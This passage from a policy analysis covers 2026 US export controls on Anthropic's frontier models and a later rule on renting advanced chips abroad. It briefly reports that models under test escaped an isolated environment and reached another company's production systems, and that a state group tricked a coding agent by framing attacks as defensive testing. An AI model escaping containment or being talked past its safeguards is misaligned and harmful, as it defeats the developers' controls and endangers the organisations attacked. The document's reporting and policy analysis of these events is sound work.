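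Officials then had to treat the use of a model as an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered both sending the model abroad and releasing it to a foreign national. The second part relied on the deemed-export rule, so an Anthropic engineer from London working in San Francisco on a temporary visa would need the same permission as a customer in London, though a permanent resident would not.

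Answering a customer's question probably doesn't release the model, because the customer receives only text and never sees the weights or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code behind it. Those opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS didn't already have that power.

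The government would probably reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs. If that laborious extraction doesn't make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model one.

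Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another basis, under which a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make something already on the control list. The user certainly receives the answer, so this avoids the argument about release. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

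The letter applies worldwide, which is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about the intelligence services of a few countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services, but calls a license requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. Before the letter became public, Lawfare called the legal framework at least "facially plausible".

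No court ruled on whether the department had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, made that argument, among others, in a lawsuit filed on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Why Anthropic could not separate foreign users

A server exporter has a buyer's name, a delivery address and a building it can visit, but a company that sells access to a model may have only an email address, an IP address and a registration form, as the R Street Institute points out. The form doesn't ask for nationality, and users can hide their location with a virtual private network. Even accurate location data would not have identified foreigners inside the United States, whom the letter also covered. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said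 it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Many people also use a model without having an account with its developer. Suppose a software company builds Fable 5 into a coding tool and sells the tool to a bank. Anthropic receives the requests through the software company's account, but the person typing might be a Canadian employee of the bank. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advised businesses to check which of their internal tools and automated agents could send requests to the restricted models.

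With more time, a developer could screen users better. Banks routinely check customers' identities, and Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect data on citizenship. Such checks would stop some foreign users and inconvenience everyone else, but an American could still ask the model a question and forward the answer to someone abroad or to a foreign national in the US.

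### Was this the first export control on a model?

The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model and the first to restrict access. Many accounts call it the first use of export controls on AI models, but BIS had placed the weights of the largest closed models on the control list in January 2025, as ECCN 4E091. At the time, ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described that rule as the first export control on AI models. BIS never enforced the rule, but Harvard Law Review is wrong that the agency had already rescinded it.

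| | Rule of January 2025 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access to them |
| Whom it bound | Every company with such weights | Anthropic |
| Use over the internet | No new restriction | License needed for any foreign person |
| Publication | In the official record | Private, until Bloomberg published it on June 16 |
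| Enforcement | None | Immediate, for 18 days |

Enforcing 4E091 would not have solved the department's problem, which was foreign use of the models rather than the transfer of their weights.

### Why the older measures did not fit

The older measures could do little about Fable 5 because its developer was American and had trained it on chips it could legally use. Officials would have learned from a training-run report that a large model was coming, but they had already helped test this one. Better security against theft would not have helped either, since nobody had stolen the weights.

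A foreign intelligence service needed only an account and a way past the safeguards to use the model's abilities, not 16,000 GPUs or a stolen copy of the model. The danger depended on who was using the model and what the safeguards let through, and officials can't learn either from the number of chips a company owns.

An is-informed letter could address that problem within hours, but only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. It would do almost nothing about a model its developer had already published.

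### The government's role after July

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other agencies had not reviewed the letter because is-informed letters don't need such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

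That answer makes it difficult to call the June 2 framework voluntary. OpenAI had already adapted by limiting its June 26 release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

That process remained secret. Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* on July 29 that the framework was almost ready, though there were doubts about what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was truly voluntary. The White House finished it in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing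 system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question directly affects Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable before the launch.

The most serious incident of the summer happened during testing and did not involve a public release. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how companies deploy and contain them. A review just before release would come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

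On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These could reach a company's work before release. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

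On October 16, the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more specific advice on incidents during training and testing. Their ten practices, summarized in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, include expecting that AI agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in developers' controls, and building ways to stop an agent quickly. This advice fits the Hugging Face incident better than a release review does, but developers don't have to follow it.

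The Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was poorly equipped for a larger role. An Associated Press story in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its safety reports on some AI systems. That autumn, officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring the center money and influence.

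Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine the models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

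The bill was still in committee in mid-November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), incoming committee chairs were promising investigations of AI companies and chip sales, but it was unclear what form any new AI policy would take.

### Was the letter justified?

Supporters of the letter can point to a case of misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about 30 organizations. The group had tricked the model by presenting the attacks as defensive testing, and the model then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. According to Anthropic, a preview of its most advanced model later found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Officials had reason to take seriously a report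 of a way around such a model's safeguards.

Officials also had reason to act before they knew everything. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer describes a fast, broad suspension as the cautious choice, since officials can restore access later but can't take back an ability once it has spread. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but it needs more support if the pause continues after officials have examined the evidence.

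Anthropic disputed the evidence. It said that weaker models, including competitors' products, could find the same flaws, and that recalling every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no technical rebuttal, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had addressed one technique and made its promises. Either the original danger was fairly small, or the letter served partly as leverage in the talks.

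The objections to the procedure are stronger. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly announcing major policies in private letters to individual companies. A private letter is quick, which is useful in an emergency, but other developers can't tell from it how to avoid getting one.

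Former Biden official Chris McGuire took a middle position. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, he credited the administration with recognizing that powerful models need regulation but called its methods reactive and "fairly chaotic". He also called it "insane" that Canadians had lost access to American models while loopholes still let China get the chips used to make them.

Nationality is a crude measure of risk. If Anthropic had been able to apply the letter as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost access.

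### Allies and the loss of access

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hampered allies' cyber defenses. The practical harm over 18 days was probably limited, since Anthropic's older models still worked and most successful break-ins exploit basic security failures. The lasting harm was to allies' trust, because they had learned that Washington could withdraw a model within hours.

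Most of these countries cannot realistically build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with their neighbors and keep open models in reserve.

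Washington can't withdraw an open model that a country has already downloaded, but by mid-2026 most of the leading open models were Chinese. Trump's officials had defended chip sales by arguing that foreign customers cut off from American products would turn to Chinese suppliers. The June letter gave America's allies the same reason to consider Chinese models.

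## November 2026: controls on renting chips abroad

After restricting two finished models in June 2026, officials returned to chips. On November 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if they know that the data center gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.

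BIS's earlier chip rules mostly depended on who received the hardware, but a company that rents access to chips receives none. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that rented computing power could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the military balance.

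### Renting what they could not buy

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s and installs them near Kuala Lumpur. A developer in Hangzhou rents them, sends its code and training text over the internet, and downloads the weights when the run finishes. The chips never leave Malaysia. BIS's control on weights would not have stopped the download either, because BIS never enforced it and a run of this size would normally have stayed far below its threshold.

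In October 2023 BIS required a license to send chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS did not specify whether this requirement covered chips that a data center bought for itself and then rented to a Chinese customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. Many companies assumed it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

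BIS discouraged the practice in May 2025 but did not ban it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a policy statement that treated training a model for a Chinese company in a rented data center as a warning sign of possible weapons or military intelligence work. A foreign company could be added to the Entity List for such training if the model could support that work.

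Malaysia also tightened its rules that summer, after reports that a Chinese company had trained language models there on Nvidia servers. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reports that the country began to require permits for all high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving it. Permits can help catch smugglers, but they do little about companies that rent chips inside Malaysia.

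### What needs a license

The new control covers advanced AI chips and servers sent to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. The group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the rule is aimed mainly at China. No license exceptions apply, and officials review applications case by case.

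An operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. BIS counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system, even if the only link between them is digital. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the limit as also applying to the combined access of all covered customers, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed it.

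A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. It would struggle to combine the chips for one large training run, which needs fast links between them. But it could use them for separate experiments or to serve customers, and Chinese developers are short of computing power for both.

Renting chips through another company does not remove the license requirement. If a Singaporean start-up rents chips to train a model for a client in Beijing, the chip supplier still needs a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the requirement also applies to supplying the client with models.

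The rule can also apply long after a sale, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a transfer within the foreign country. An operator therefore needs a license before its Chinese business grows past the limit, even if the chips arrived years earlier for other customers. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and suppliers have to warn their buyers about it.

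Data centers that already exceeded the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these operators would be breaking. The threat could still work, because an operator that loses access to Nvidia's next chips will find it hard to keep any customers.

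BIS exempted data centers that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. An online store or a short-video app could use this exception, but not for a system that generates new content. The same chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so BIS will depend on the operator to notice a change in use.

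American companies get no exception for data centers they run abroad. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster in Malaysia may therefore be able to rent one in Texas. Officials can more easily inspect a site in Texas, but BIS never finalized the 2024 proposal that would have required American cloud companies to report large foreign training runs.

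The treatment of a Chinese company now depends on whether it buys or rents, and where:

| What the company wants | Treatment under the chip controls |
|---|---|
| To buy B200s for Shanghai | License, normally refused |
| To buy H200s for Shanghai | License, decided case by case |
| To buy B200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia | License, normally refused |
| To rent 1,000 B200s in Malaysia | License, decided case by case |
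| To rent 300 B200s in a large Malaysian data center with no other Chinese customers | Below the new limit |
| To rent 1,000 B200s in Texas | Outside the new rule |

For rentals, the supplier or the data center applies for the license. BIS still treats renting less strictly than buying. It normally refuses to let a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary own B200s, but it might let the same subsidiary rent them.

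### How much computing power that leaves

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s would exceed the limit, as would five of Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. If 760 H100s run for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, they complete:

760 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations

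WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low". It is roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order required developers to report a training run, and less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer receive each year without a license.

Using 760 H800s, a Chinese company could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months without exceeding the limit.

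The largest known rentals are far above the limit. The 36,000 Blackwell chips reportedly going into Malaysian data centers for ByteDance would have a TPP more than 100 times the limit if they are B200s. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3's training run used six to nine times as many Blackwell chips as the limit would allow. BIS has set the limit low enough to catch most training runs that matter now. But better algorithms will let developers do more below it, and BIS will have to decide whether to lower it further.

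### Knowing the customer's customer

Under this rule, a chip seller has to find out whom the buyer serves, whereas before it mainly had to ask who was buying. To show that it didn't know about a restricted use, the seller must get information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership, partly because Chinese companies might otherwise rent through spun-off businesses.

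Under the rule, if a data center refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS now presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller therefore takes a legal risk by shipping to an operator that keeps its customer list secret.

Honest operators may also be reluctant to share that list, because the seller supplies their competitors. An ownership check won't identify a company that works for a Chinese client but isn't owned by it. The rule covers such an arrangement, but it can't be enforced until someone discovers the arrangement.

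### Five countries and the foundries

BIS now also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. It considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Officials decide these applications case by case, looking at how well each country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS.

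Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, but their suppliers have to send BIS detailed monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The exemption makes sense if American parent companies are easier to hold responsible. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets, though the limit on Chinese customers still applies to them.

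The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Commerce also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

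The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at foreign foundries. Since January 2025, foundries have been required to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, and BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption. The change may also disrupt companies from friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under the new conditions, so those without individual approval will have trouble immediately.

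### Was renting already illegal?

BIS advised that remote use of software is generally not an export, and it gave similar advice about renting chips. In 2009 it said that providing computing power falls outside the Export Administration Regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Cloud companies designed their compliance systems around that advice.

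On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the act would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it already does for exports. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a matching bill, but neither version had become law when BIS issued its rule. BIS had supported the legislation, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power.

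The best defense of the rule is that BIS is still regulating chips. For years it has restricted exports based on their intended use, including exports of ordinary goods to advanced chip plants. If BIS stops Nvidia from shipping servers to a data center because of who the data center's customers are, it is controlling an export in the usual sense.

The defense is weaker for chips that are already abroad, because no chips move when a Malaysian operator signs a contract with a new Chinese customer. The regulations define a transfer to include a change in how someone uses a product, which helps BIS. But that reading lets the agency control a service through the machines that provide it, which is close to what the unpassed bill would have authorized.

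BIS also claimed that some rentals had been illegal since 2023. In its view, the older restriction on sending chips abroad "for an entity" in China applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. BIS urged companies that had violated this restriction to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

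BIS's interpretation has some merit. If a Malaysian company builds a data center because ByteDance has promised to rent nearly all of it, the chips are arguably "for" ByteDance, whoever owns them. But BIS did not publish that test in 2023, and its May 2025 guidance treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign, which would be odd if such training were already illegal. A company accused of breaking the older rule would probably cite that guidance along with the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

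Operators that apply for a license to continue an existing service also tell BIS about business that it may consider a past violation, but if they don't apply, they risk losing future chips. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force.

### Treasury against Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely attribute their rules to other parts of government. Former Biden official Chris McGuire thought the wording suggested that others had pushed a reluctant Commerce Department to finish the rule, according to Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* (2026).

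Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in 2025 had called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip, was now the leading advocate of stricter controls and had pushed for action for months. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump's efforts to win over Xi Jinping and other advisers' doubts had slowed the process. Caputo and Curi (2026), citing unnamed sources in the Axios report *Scoop*, put more of the blame on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Their sources said Trump had approved action on Nvidia's chip sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled.

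The dispute became public over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 13 Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but "Commerce has the pen". The company had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. It has denied there is evidence of illegal shipments, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

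Officials had been working on the rule since at least August.

On November 16, Trump said he understood "both sides" of the dispute and would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). He acknowledged that Lutnick "might have delayed" action against Megaspeed, but said the aim was to avoid a "blow-up with China" (Hindustan Times, *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*). Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10.

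A rule that leaves licenses to case-by-case review suits a president who hasn't decided how to treat chip rentals by Chinese customers. He could approve large rentals, or refuse them all, without changing the rule's text.

### Beijing and the Shenzhen summit

The week before, Chinese officials had warned the United States against further limits on chip exports, saying these would disrupt global supply chains. Washington prepared for a possible response. China could still retaliate strongly because the truce over rare earths was due to expire in January.

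Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule restricting China's access to chips took effect. Bessent planned to discuss AI safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies with Vice Premier He Lifeng there.

The rule lasted at least beyond the week of the summit. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a guide Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney published on December 3, still described the restrictions as they stood in November.

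### Nvidia stops shipping to China

On November 17, the day after the rule became public, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Those sales had totaled $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included none. Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

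The $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). If all of it had come from H200s at $30,000 each, it would represent about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the H200s and similar chips that BIS had approved by May.

The timing of the halt suggests that politics was at least part of the reason. Huang had been the main advocate of H200 sales to China, and members of both parties were demanding documents and testimony about them. Beijing's import limits also gave Nvidia little reason to send more chips, since some were reportedly already waiting in Hong Kong, but China had restricted imports since January and Nvidia had kept selling. The new rule doesn't explain the halt, because it left the January policy on H200 sales to China unchanged.

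Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to navigate these issues "very carefully", according to The Straits Times. The halt in H200 shipments came just as BIS was restricting Chinese developers' main legal source of Blackwell computing power. Tencent, whose president had complained about the limits on renting, was also among the companies permitted to buy H200s.
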